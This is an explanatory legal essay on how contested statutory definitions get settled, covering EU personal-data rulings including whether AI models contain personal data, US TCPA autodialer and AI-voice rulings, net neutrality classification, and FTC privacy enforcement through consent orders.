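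## When does information stop being personal data?

Nobody in the dispute over Meta's ads denied that Meta held personal data. The GDPR covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and its Recital 26 leaves anonymous information outside the law. A company whose data are anonymous needs no legal ground for using them, and nobody can demand a copy or object. The definition of personal data sets the law's scope, but it works as the GDPR's largest exemption because it can release whole industries, not just individuals who keep address books.

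The word "identifiable" causes most of the difficulty. Suppose a hospital replaces the names on 10,000 scans with random codes, which lawyers call pseudonymisation, keeps the list that matches codes to patients, and sends the scans to a software company. On the absolute reading, the scans are personal data for everybody as long as anybody can identify the patients, so the software company has the same duties as the hospital. On the relative reading, whether the scans are personal data depends on who holds them, and the company may have no duties at all.

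Both readings have drawbacks. The absolute reading can require the company to inform patients it has no way of finding. Under the relative reading, whether the law covers a file can depend on who holds it, and patients may struggle to find out where their scans went.

### An internet address and a failed bank

German federal websites used to log each visitor's IP address, the number that lets a computer receive data over the internet, along with the page visited, any search terms and the time. Many visitors had a dynamic address, which changes with each new connection, so only their internet provider could tell whose it was. Patrick Breyer, who had visited some of these sites, sued to stop the government from keeping his address after his visits. A German appeals court took the relative view, holding that the address was personal data in the government's hands only if the visitor had revealed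 who they were, for example by typing in an email address.

Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice which reading was right, and the Court answered in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Its reasoning at first favoured the absolute reading. The definition covers people who can be identified "indirectly", and the recital counts the means that "any other person" might use, so one organisation need not hold all the information needed to identify someone. But the Court then asked whether the government itself had a realistic way to get the missing information. It would not have one if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

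German law didn't let internet providers give subscribers' names directly to website operators. After a cyberattack, however, the government could ask the competent authority to obtain the name from the provider. That was enough to make the IP address personal data for the government.

Breyer won only in part. The CJEU also held that German law could not bar website operators from keeping such data for security unless it allowed the interests on both sides to be weighed. Both camps could cite the judgment, because it protected the data but used a largely relative test.

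The Court first applied that test to coded data nine years later. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had Spain's Banco Popular sold in June 2017 at the expense of its shareholders and some creditors. It later asked them to comment on whether they deserved compensation, and 2,855 people sent 23,822 comments. The SRB gave each comment a random 33-digit code. In June 2019 it passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Only the SRB could match the codes to names.

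The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle data, received five complaints. The Supervisor found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB should have told people this. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in April 2023 because the Supervisor hadn't checked whether Deloitte could identify anyone. On appeal, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) backed the Supervisor and the European Commission backed the SRB.

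In the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), decided on 4 September 2025, the SRB lost on its own conduct but won on the principle. The judges held that a personal opinion always relates to the person who expresses it. They also held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when an organisation collects the data, and that the collector's knowledge is what counts. The SRB knew who the authors were, so it should have named Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could find out. (The case arose under the EU institutions' own version of the GDPR, but the Court reads the two definitions alike.)

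But the CJEU rejected the Supervisor's view that coded data are personal "in all cases and for every person". Coded data may fall outside the law for a recipient such as Deloitte if it cannot undo the coding while it controls the data, and if the coding really prevents it from identifying the people, including by comparing the data with other information. The judges saw no sense in imposing duties, such as informing people, on an organisation that cannot identify them.

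This could mean that the software company in the example needs no legal ground. The hospital would keep all its duties, including telling patients about the recipients. If the company then sold the scans to an insurer that could match them with its own records, the scans would be personal data for that sale and for everything the insurer did with them. The recipient is therefore outside the law only while the data stay with people who can't identify anyone.

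Commentators differ on how new the SRB judgment was. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, says the Court had not addressed the issue before, at least in these terms, while a journal case note, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, describes the judgment as explicitly confirming the relative approach. Both descriptions seem fair. The Court had used a relative test in *Breyer* to bring data within the law's scope, and in SRB it used the test to let data fall outside the law, almost 30 years after the directive first defined personal data. The Court never decided whether Deloitte met the conditions.

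The judgment is also less strict than the household cases, perhaps partly because strict interpretation applies to exceptions and the SRB was arguing about a definition. The Court reads the definition broadly but has called it "not unlimited".

### Does an AI model contain personal data?

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and its developer can then delete the text. The model contains no file of names, but models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on, so a user who asks the right question may get a real person's details. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that such models don't store personal data. Other regulators were less sure, and in September the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position.

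The answer, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), came on 17 December, about fifteen weeks later. The EDPB refused to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and left the assessment to national regulators, case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
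2. that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, and the developer must document its case, for instance with evidence that the model resists attempts at extraction. The opinion predates the SRB judgment, and a company that runs somebody else's model might now argue that it can't identify anyone. That argument looks weaker than Deloitte's, because Deloitte never had the list of names, whereas the company has the model that the data might come from.

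The EDPB accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests for training itself if they pass the three-step test that Meta had failed on ads. Developing a chatbot to assist users can be a legitimate interest. The result then depends largely on what people could reasonably expect, including whether they had made the data public and whether they know it is online. A developer that would otherwise fail the last step can add safeguards, but these must go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

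The opinion also gives developers a strong incentive to claim anonymity. If a company trains a model unlawfully and personal data remain in it, regulators can examine whether the breach makes later use unlawful. Another company that adopts the model is expected to check how it was trained. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the breach should not affect later use. Regulators can still punish the unlawful training, but the company may keep the model.

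### Cologne and Rome

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU, starting on 27 May. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta would process personal data, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. But it found on a preliminary assessment that Meta had a legitimate interest that outweighed its users' interests, and that no less intrusive method would be equally effective.

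The judges relied partly on the EDPB's opinion. The posts were already public, Meta was removing identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. Meta's use of the posts is therefore easier to defend than the tracking in the ads case. The court's reasoning is weakest on sensitive data. It thought the GDPR's ban applied to details that users had posted about other people only once the person concerned asked for removal. That is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's 2023 statement that one sensitive item can bring a whole set of data under the ban if the items can't be separated.

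The Cologne court decided the case in urgent proceedings, which allowed no further appeal, and it didn't refer a question to the EU Court of Justice. Meta could start training four days later. In the ads dispute, a later ruling could still change Meta's daily practice, but a court that rules after training has to decide what to do with a finished model.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had acted much earlier, ordering OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, until OpenAI added privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal ground, had not adequately informed people about how it used their data, had failed to notify the Garante of a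 data breach and had no age checks. By then OpenAI had set up its European base in Ireland, so the Garante passed the file to the Irish regulator to handle any continuing violations.

The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so the first big European case on a chatbot's training data ended without a penalty. Neither the Cologne case nor the Rome case led to a Court of Justice ruling on whether legitimate interests can justify training.

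### The Commission tries to rewrite the definition

On 19 November 2025, eleven weeks after the SRB judgment, the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It had supported the SRB in court and now wanted to write the relative reading into the statute. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that had no realistic means of identifying the person, even if somebody else did. It would also not become personal for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person.

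That last sentence went further than the Court. In the SRB case, the CJEU had said that a company is indirectly handling personal data itself if it makes data available to someone able to identify people. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when coded data stop being personal.

A separate article, 88c, would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and people would get an unconditional right to object.

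The EDPB and the Supervisor answered in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. The legal news site Lexgo summarised their overall message as conditional support, but they firmly opposed the change to the definition. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, quotes their view that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected that the Commission would decide by itself how far the law reaches. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

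Member states agreed with them. Their first compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, deleted the new definition and the Commission's new power, as Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reported. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, a second compromise also rejected the AI article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But when the Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, it restored the AI article as Article 88bis and left the definition as it was.

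The campaign group noyb calls the new AI article "digital expropriation". It reads the article as presuming that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, including those of people who never used its products, and says the safeguards only repeat existing duties. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes a more modest change, in which training still needs a legitimate interest under Article 6 and people keep their right to object. Noyb's case is stronger on the right to object. It describes the right in the Council's text as the GDPR's existing one, which applies only in specific cases and is weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole, though noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article.

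The AI provisions could also start new disputes over general words. The think tank CERRE pointed out in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that the Commission's package didn't define the "operation" of AI and used phrases such as "where appropriate". It also found that member states could bring back a consent requirement, which would defeat much of the provisions' purpose.

Other critics think the Council gave regulators too much power. Its text adds an Article 29a, which moves part of the test for identifiability from the recitals into the law itself. According to a Council of the EU paper, the article also requires the EDPB to issue an opinion on when coding prevents recipients from identifying people. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, objects that this gives more power to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" made reform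 necessary. He has a point, because the EDPB argued the losing side of this question in the SRB case. But it will have to write its opinion within the limits of that judgment, and companies can challenge regulators who go beyond them.

The European Parliament approved separate amendments to the AI Act in June 2026 but had not agreed its position on the GDPR by early December. According to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and cookie rules. Negotiations with the Council can begin only once Parliament has a common position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The Commission and the Council now both want an article on AI training, so Parliament is the main obstacle to it. The new definition looks much less likely to return, because the Council would have to reverse itself.

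## Why did US telephone and internet definitions take decades to settle?

The EU's member states did not change the definition of personal data, which left its meaning mainly to one court. In American telecommunications law, an agency and several courts share that job. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet networks, usually interprets a statute first. Appeals courts in different regions then review its interpretations and sometimes disagree with each other, and the Supreme Court may not take up the question for decades.

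Congress defined the autodialer in 1991, but the Supreme Court didn't decide what the definition meant until 2021. In 1996 Congress wrote the definitions that determine whether internet providers have the duties of telephone companies, and the FCC was still changing its reading of them in 2024.

### One comma in the autodialer definition

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 restricts calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, unless the person called has agreed. At the time, telemarketers used machines that generated telephone numbers at random or in order. Random dialling could reach an emergency line, and dialling in order could tie up every line in an office.

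US law defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and to dial those numbers. The words after the comma might apply to both "store" and "produce", or only to "produce".

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) turned on this question. Facebook let users ask for a text message whenever somebody logged in to their account from a new device. Noah Duguid received such texts although he had never had a Facebook account, and he couldn't get them to stop. Facebook's system kept a database of phone numbers and sent the texts automatically. The two readings treat it differently:

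- On the wide reading, the number generator matters only for equipment that produces numbers. Facebook's system stored numbers and dialled them, so it was an autodialer.
- On the narrow reading, the equipment must use a number generator whether it stores numbers or produces them. Facebook's system took its numbers from a database, so it wasn't an autodialer.

A machine that dials numbers in sequence, such as 555-0100 and then 555-0101, is an autodialer under either reading. The dispute was about equipment that dials from a list, like the systems that send pharmacy reminders or bank fraud alerts.

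A lot of money depended on the definition of an autodialer. The TCPA lets people who receive unlawful calls or faxes sue for at least $500 each time without proving a loss. A judge can triple that if the sender broke the law knowingly, for a maximum of $1,500 per violation, according to Courthouse News. A shop that texts a sale notice to 100,000 people without their consent could owe $50 million to $150 million if its equipment counts as an autodialer, although each recipient lost only a few seconds.

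Few people would go to court over $500, but a lawyer who represents all the recipients in a class action has good reason to. In a case against a pest-control company, one customer claimed $36,000 for himself and millions more for the class, according to Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*. Companies had as much reason to contest the definition, since many claims depended entirely on it. So American courts kept getting cases about this one sentence, while the EU's household exemption reached the Court of Justice only a few times in 25 years.

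### The FCC widened the term and the courts narrowed it

In 1992 the FCC thought that speed dialling fell outside the Act because the phone doesn't generate the numbers. Telemarketers then moved to customer lists and to predictive dialers, programs that call the next number on a list shortly before an agent is free to talk. The FCC decided in 2003 that predictive dialers were autodialers, and confirmed this in 2008. In 2015 it voted three to two that a device's "capacity" also included what it could do after a modification, for example with new software.

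In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected the FCC's 2015 reading because it would have let an app turn almost any smartphone into an autodialer. The judges gave the example of a woman who texts a party invitation to ten people without their prior consent, and who would owe them at least $5,000 on the FCC's reading. They also found that the FCC had given contradictory answers on whether an autodialer had to generate numbers or could simply dial from a list.

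After that, trial courts had no clear FCC reading to follow, and the appeals courts disagreed. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held in 2018 that a device need only store numbers and dial them automatically to count as an autodialer. The Second and Sixth Circuits joined it in 2020, while the Third, Seventh and Eleventh chose the narrow reading. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA's Definition of Autodialer* (2021) calls this split "contentious". A company could owe millions of dollars in Los Angeles for texts that would have brought no liability in Chicago, even if it used the same equipment.

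On 1 April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook, though Justice Samuel Alito agreed only with the result. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the Court that a phrase at the end of a list normally applies to the whole list, and that the comma before the phrase supported this reading. The narrow reading also fit Congress's concern in 1991 about machines that call emergency lines at random or tie up all of an office's phone lines. The wide reading would have covered "virtually all modern cell phones".

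Duguid reasonably argued that companies had largely stopped using number generators, so a definition that required one would soon cover almost nothing. Sotomayor answered that the Court "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology". Each side was probably right about the consequences of the other's reading. The definition fitted the machines of 1991, but by 2021 it could be read to cover either nearly every phone or hardly any commercial equipment.

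Congress could have updated the 1991 autodialer definition. Mintz's *Monthly TCPA Digest* (2022) describes the Robotext Scam Prevention Act, a bill that would have extended the definition to more kinds of devices. It didn't pass, and the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) still gives the 1991 wording as the law. The Supreme Court's ruling largely settled the autodialer question. Plaintiffs relied on a footnote in Sotomayor's opinion about random selection from a stored list, but even the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2022.

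### Trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC

The FCC's readings lasted so long partly because of the Hobbs Act, which governs challenges to orders from the FCC and some other agencies. Only appeals courts can "determine the validity" of most FCC orders, and challengers must file within 60 days, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explains. Seven appeals courts had concluded that trial judges therefore had to apply the FCC's reading in later lawsuits, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025). In those regions, a company that opened in 2010 couldn't argue at trial that a 2003 FCC order had misread the statute it interpreted.

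The Supreme Court ended this rule in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about another definition in the TCPA. A chiropractic practice sued McKesson, a medical supplier, over unsolicited faxes from 2009 and 2010. In 2019, while the case was in court, the FCC decided that an online fax service was not a "telephone facsimile machine". The lower courts followed that decision, which removed a large part of the claim. The justices held 6–3 that trial judges must interpret the statute themselves and give the agency's view "appropriate respect", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. The old rule had protected the company in this case, so it didn't always help plaintiffs.

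Judges soon began to disagree about questions that the FCC had seemed to settle. The FCC had treated text messages as calls since 2003, but about a month after *McLaughlin*, two trial courts reached opposite conclusions about them on the same day (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit became the first appeals court to decide whether people can sue over texts under the Act's do-not-call provision, and it said no. One reason it gave was that nobody sent a text message until 1992, a year after Congress wrote "telephone call" (Manatt, *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*, 2026).

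Six months earlier the Ninth Circuit had held that texts are calls, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are "Calls" Under the TCPA* (2026). The two rulings concern different parts of the Act, so they don't formally conflict, but a company that sends texts nationwide now has to know about both. The Act requires "prior express consent" for certain calls, and the FCC had long required telemarketers to get it in writing. In the pest-control case, the Fifth Circuit also ruled against the FCC, finding no such requirement in the statute and accepting oral consent.

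### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

The TCPA also restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, FCC (2024) announced a unanimous ruling, effective immediately, that AI-generated voices are "artificial". Callers who use them therefore need consent unless an exemption applies. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), this is true even if a live person controls the voice during the call.

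The FCC's ruling that the TCPA covers AI calls doesn't depend on the Act's definition of an autodialer. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) quotes the Act's ban on mobile calls that use an autodialer "or" an artificial or prerecorded voice, so either is enough. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in May 2026 that a scam call with a cloned voice would not legally be a robocall unless the caller also used an autodialer. That is hard to reconcile with the "or" in the Act.

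The ruling was still in force in 2026, but since *McLaughlin* a trial judge can disagree with it. I expect most judges to accept its main point, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The FCC's view of calls with a live person is easier to attack. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* that the restriction covers only calls that begin with an artificial or prerecorded voice, according to *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026). A campaign might now have a person say hello and then switch to an AI voice, though no appeals court has ruled on that.

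In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, petitioned the FCC for an exemption that would let political callers reach mobile phones with AI voices without consent. Its president argued that political speech deserved the same treatment as calls about "package deliveries, bank accounts, and doctor's appointments" (quoted in Token Runner, *Robocalls Before the Midterms*, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center warned of deepfakes that mimic recognisable voices (Rouzer, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, 2026). The FCC took comments until 19 October, and a spokesperson told Reuters that it had "zero plans" to act. Bills in Congress would write rules for AI calls into the statute, but by May 2026 no committee had held a hearing on them.

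### Internet access changed category with the presidency

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes two kinds of service. A telecommunications service carries information between points that the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". An information service is "the offering of a capability" for storing, processing or retrieving information, among other things, over telecommunications. Companies that sell telecommunications services are common carriers, like traditional telephone companies. They must charge reasonable rates and serve customers without discrimination. Information services escape these duties, so their definition works as an exemption. (It also affects which agency is in charge, since the Federal Trade Commission has no power over common carriers.)

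Internet access fits both definitions reasonably well. When a subscriber streams a film from Netflix, the internet provider carries the film unchanged to the subscriber's home, much as a telephone company carries a conversation. But the subscriber is also paying for the ability to retrieve films, which sounds like an information service.

In 2002 the FCC classified internet access over cable as an information service only, although the Ninth Circuit had held two years earlier that the cable connection was a telecommunications service. In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), six Supreme Court justices found the word "offering" ambiguous and accepted the FCC's reading. The decision also allowed an agency's reading to displace an earlier court's reading. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that claims not to offer delivery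 but will bring a pizza to your house if you order one.

Neither view became permanent:

| FCC decision | Classification of internet access | President | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable) | Information service | Bush | Supreme Court deferred (2005) |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Obama | D.C. Circuit deferred (2016) |
| 2017 | Information service | Trump | D.C. Circuit deferred (2019) |
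| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Biden | Sixth Circuit overturned it (2025) |

The reversals followed elections because of how Congress designed the FCC. The president nominates its five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, and chooses the chair, so a new president's party soon has a majority. The votes in 2015, 2017 and 2024 were all three to two.

Party majorities only partly explain the delay, because courts usually stop an agency from reading the same words in opposite ways. *Chevron* allowed the FCC to do so because the Supreme Court had found the definition ambiguous. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the FCC could change its interpretation if it gave adequate reasons.

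The fight over net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, also came to depend on the definition. Democrats on the FCC wanted the rules, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers. Commissions that wanted them therefore first had to reclassify internet access as a common carrier service, a change that commissions opposed to the rules had to reverse. Congress passed none of the bills introduced on either side. Judicial deference to the FCC may have made compromise less attractive, since the losing party could hope to get everything it wanted after the next election.

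The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* before the Sixth Circuit decided the industry's challenge to the 2024 decision. On 2 January 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185*, a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit held that internet access is an information service. The judges relied on the word "capability", reasoning that a provider doesn't have to process or store anything as long as it gives customers the ability to retrieve what others have stored. They also pointed out that another part of the 1996 Act describes an information service "that provides access to the Internet". The FCC had followed that reading for most of the period since 1996, which counted in its favour under *Loper Bright*.

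The FCC's best objection was that if connecting people to somebody else's information is enough to make a service an information service, then telephone companies offer one too, although they are the standard example of a common carrier. The judges replied that "information" in the Act means stored data, which a friend's words on the phone are not. The FCC then raised voicemail and recorded call menus, which do involve stored data, but this did not persuade the judges. Their distinction is workable, but I don't think the text makes it as clear as they suggested.

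*Brand X* had reached the same result, but the Sixth Circuit judges said it didn't bind them. They read *Loper Bright* as protecting only the particular agency order that the Supreme Court had upheld, and they were reviewing a new one. Other appeals courts can disagree with the Sixth Circuit.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) suggested that the ruling might end a "20-year saga". Free Press' *Intervenors' Petition for Rehearing En Banc* asked the full court to rehear the case, but in August 2025 the public-interest groups behind it said they would not go to the Supreme Court. The question isn't strictly settled, but a future FCC would have to persuade judges that its reading is the best one, and a change of administration would no longer be enough. The exemption covers only federal duties. California, Washington and New York have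 their own net neutrality rules, which the FCC probably can't override, because courts have held that it can't displace state law in an area where it has no authority.

### The EU settled its net neutrality dispute in under six years

The EU's open internet regulation, adopted in November 2015, requires all internet access providers to treat all traffic equally, so no one first has to decide whether a provider is a kind of telephone company. Providers may manage traffic for technical reasons but not commercial ones, and the recitals require the exceptions to be interpreted strictly.

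The regulation didn't mention zero-rating, in which a provider doesn't count certain apps against a customer's data allowance. Article 3(2) lets providers and customers agree on prices and data volumes, and providers argued that this covered zero-rating.

The Hungarian company Telenor sold a package with one gigabyte of data and unlimited use of six apps, including Facebook and WhatsApp. Once a customer had used the gigabyte, the six apps still worked normally, but Telenor slowed everything else. The Hungarian regulator ordered it to stop. Telenor replied that customers had agreed to the package and that the regulator had to show that the package actually limited their rights. A Budapest court referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

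In *Telenor Magyarország Zrt. v Nemzeti Média- és Hírközlési Hatóság Elnöke* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a provider can't contract out of equal treatment. Telenor slowed down the apps it didn't zero-rate for commercial reasons, which was unlawful in itself, so the regulator didn't have to measure any effect on customers. The ruling didn't ban zero-rating as such, and a provider could apparently still offer it if all apps slowed down together when the data allowance ran out. BEREC, the body of European telecom regulators, had taken broadly that position since 2016, according to a journal comment with the same title as the case.

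A year later the Court went much further. German courts had asked about restrictions attached to zero-rating options. Telekom Deutschland limited video speed for customers who chose its StreamOn option, and Vodafone's option didn't work abroad or when customers shared their phone's connection with another device. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *'Zero tariff' options are contrary to the regulation on open internet access* (2021), the options themselves were unlawful because they distinguished between types of traffic for commercial reasons, so the restrictions were unlawful too.

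The Court gave this answer two years after the first German reference and less than six years after the EU adopted the regulation. One court had the final word, and a new government could not reverse its reading without new legislation. The quick ruling hurt providers who had relied on BEREC's more lenient guidance. It also hurt customers who liked streaming music without using up their data, because the Court didn't consider whether the options made them better off. In April 2022 the German regulator ordered both companies to stop selling the options and to end existing contracts by the end of March 2023.

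## How did the US Federal Trade Commission make rules case by case?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has mostly dealt with one company at a time, whereas the FCC published most of its interpretations of telecommunications law in orders that covered a whole industry. Since the late 1990s the FTC has produced much of American privacy law through settlements, and for most of that period hardly any judges examined its interpretation of the statute.

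### Two adjectives and a three-part test

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The 1914 Act banned only unfair methods of competition. Congress added the current wording in 1938, after courts had limited the ban to practices that harmed competitors. Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit recounted that a Senate committee had considered listing unfair practices, but concluded that if it listed twenty, businesses could invent more.

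A practice is deceptive, roughly speaking, if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. An app that promises not to share its users' location and then sells it is a simple example. Unfairness is harder to pin down, because the company need not have promised anything. In the 1970s the FTC tried to use the word to regulate advertising to children. The campaign was so controversial that Congress asked the agency to explain what it thought "unfair" meant. The FTC answered with a policy statement in 1980, and Congress copied its test into the Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

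1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC can write detailed rules under Section 5, but a 1975 statute makes this very slow by requiring an industry-wide investigation, staff reports and public hearings with cross-examination. Two lawyers noted in 2010 that the FTC hadn't gone through the procedure for 32 years.

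The FTC relied on consent orders. Its staff investigate a company, usually in private, and propose a complaint and an order. If the company signs, it gives up its right to go to court. The agency then invites public comments for 30 days, and the commissioners vote on whether to make the order final.

A company often pays nothing for a first violation of Section 5, but it can owe a civil penalty for each later violation of the resulting order. In 2011, for example, Google settled a complaint about its social network Buzz by agreeing to an order that required a privacy programme, which outside assessors would check for 20 years. In 2012 it paid a record $22.5 million, about five hours of its revenue, for violating that order.

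### A common law without judges

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Solove and Hartzog argued that these settlements worked like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. The FTC had issued more than 170 privacy complaints by then. Of the 154 they analysed, only six had no accompanying settlement, and just one case had produced a judicial opinion. In 86 of the settlements, at least some duties lasted 20 years.

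A consent order binds only the company that signs it, but privacy lawyers advise other clients to avoid whatever the FTC has just complained about. Former FTC officials told Solove and Hartzog that the agency intended this, because it could pursue only a small fraction of violators. FTC staff also cited earlier orders in internal memos proposing new cases. Many states have their own versions of Section 5, and their courts often look to the FTC's interpretations.

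The strongest evidence that the FTC made rules case by case is that its complaints became more specific. The first ones mostly concerned broken promises. Over the years, its data security complaints began to list particular failures, such as storing passwords in readable text or leaving a website open to well-known attacks, and companies could use those complaints as a checklist.

However, the evidence for the orders' influence is weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from privacy lawyers and former officials, who have some reason to think that FTC orders matter. One of them, David Vladeck, also said that the staff would not bring a close case. If that is right, the settlements show which practices the FTC considers clearly unlawful but reveal little about the boundary between lawful and unlawful practices, which courts usually find by deciding close cases.

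Critics objected that nobody had tested the FTC's view. The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* argues that the agency's process differs so much from a lawsuit that its results probably differ too. Baker, Hazlett and colleagues (2017), in *Regulators in Cyberia*, a paper for the conservative Federalist Society, complained that the FTC obtains terms from one company without judicial review and then enforces them against others. Solove and Hartzog partly agreed, acknowledging that a settlement might suit one company and be unworkable for others, and that the FTC could in theory bully small firms to set an example for large ones.

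### Three tests in court

Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. They took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC's complaint, Wyndham's hotels stored card numbers in readable text, and at least one hotel's system used "micros" as both the user name and password. Wyndham refused to settle. It argued that Section 5 didn't cover data security and that, if it did, the FTC had never told companies what it required.

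The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected both arguments on 24 August 2015. Wyndham had warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets for being sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped should hardly be immune from liability.

The judges held that Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute meant, but not of the FTC's detailed view of what it required. A civil law that regulates business fails only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all", as *Third Circuit Not Hospitable to Wyndham* (JD Supra) quotes the opinion. The three-part test compares costs and benefits, and a company that has already suffered two break-ins can guess how the comparison might come out. Skeath's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham* reported the outcome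 as a clear win for the agency.

The ruling was less clearly a win for the common law theory. The FTC (2014) had argued that its complaints and consent judgments identified the basic duties Wyndham neglected. The judges gave weight to the complaints and to an FTC guidebook for businesses, but they agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders had been of little use, since the orders contained no admission of liability and dealt with future conduct. The court ruled only on whether the case could go ahead. Wyndham settled that December by accepting a consent order, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

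The second company to fight was LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. In 2008, a security firm found a file of LabMD patients' records on a file-sharing network and offered to sell the company help. LabMD refused, and the firm passed its findings to the FTC. An FTC administrative law judge dismissed the case, but the commissioners overturned that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had already closed, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

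On 6 June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, threw out the order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but held that the FTC could not enforce an order that prohibited nothing specific and told the company to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (Mondaq, *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*). They also said that Congress "could not have envisioned" such a scheme (Bloomberg Law, *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order*, 2018).

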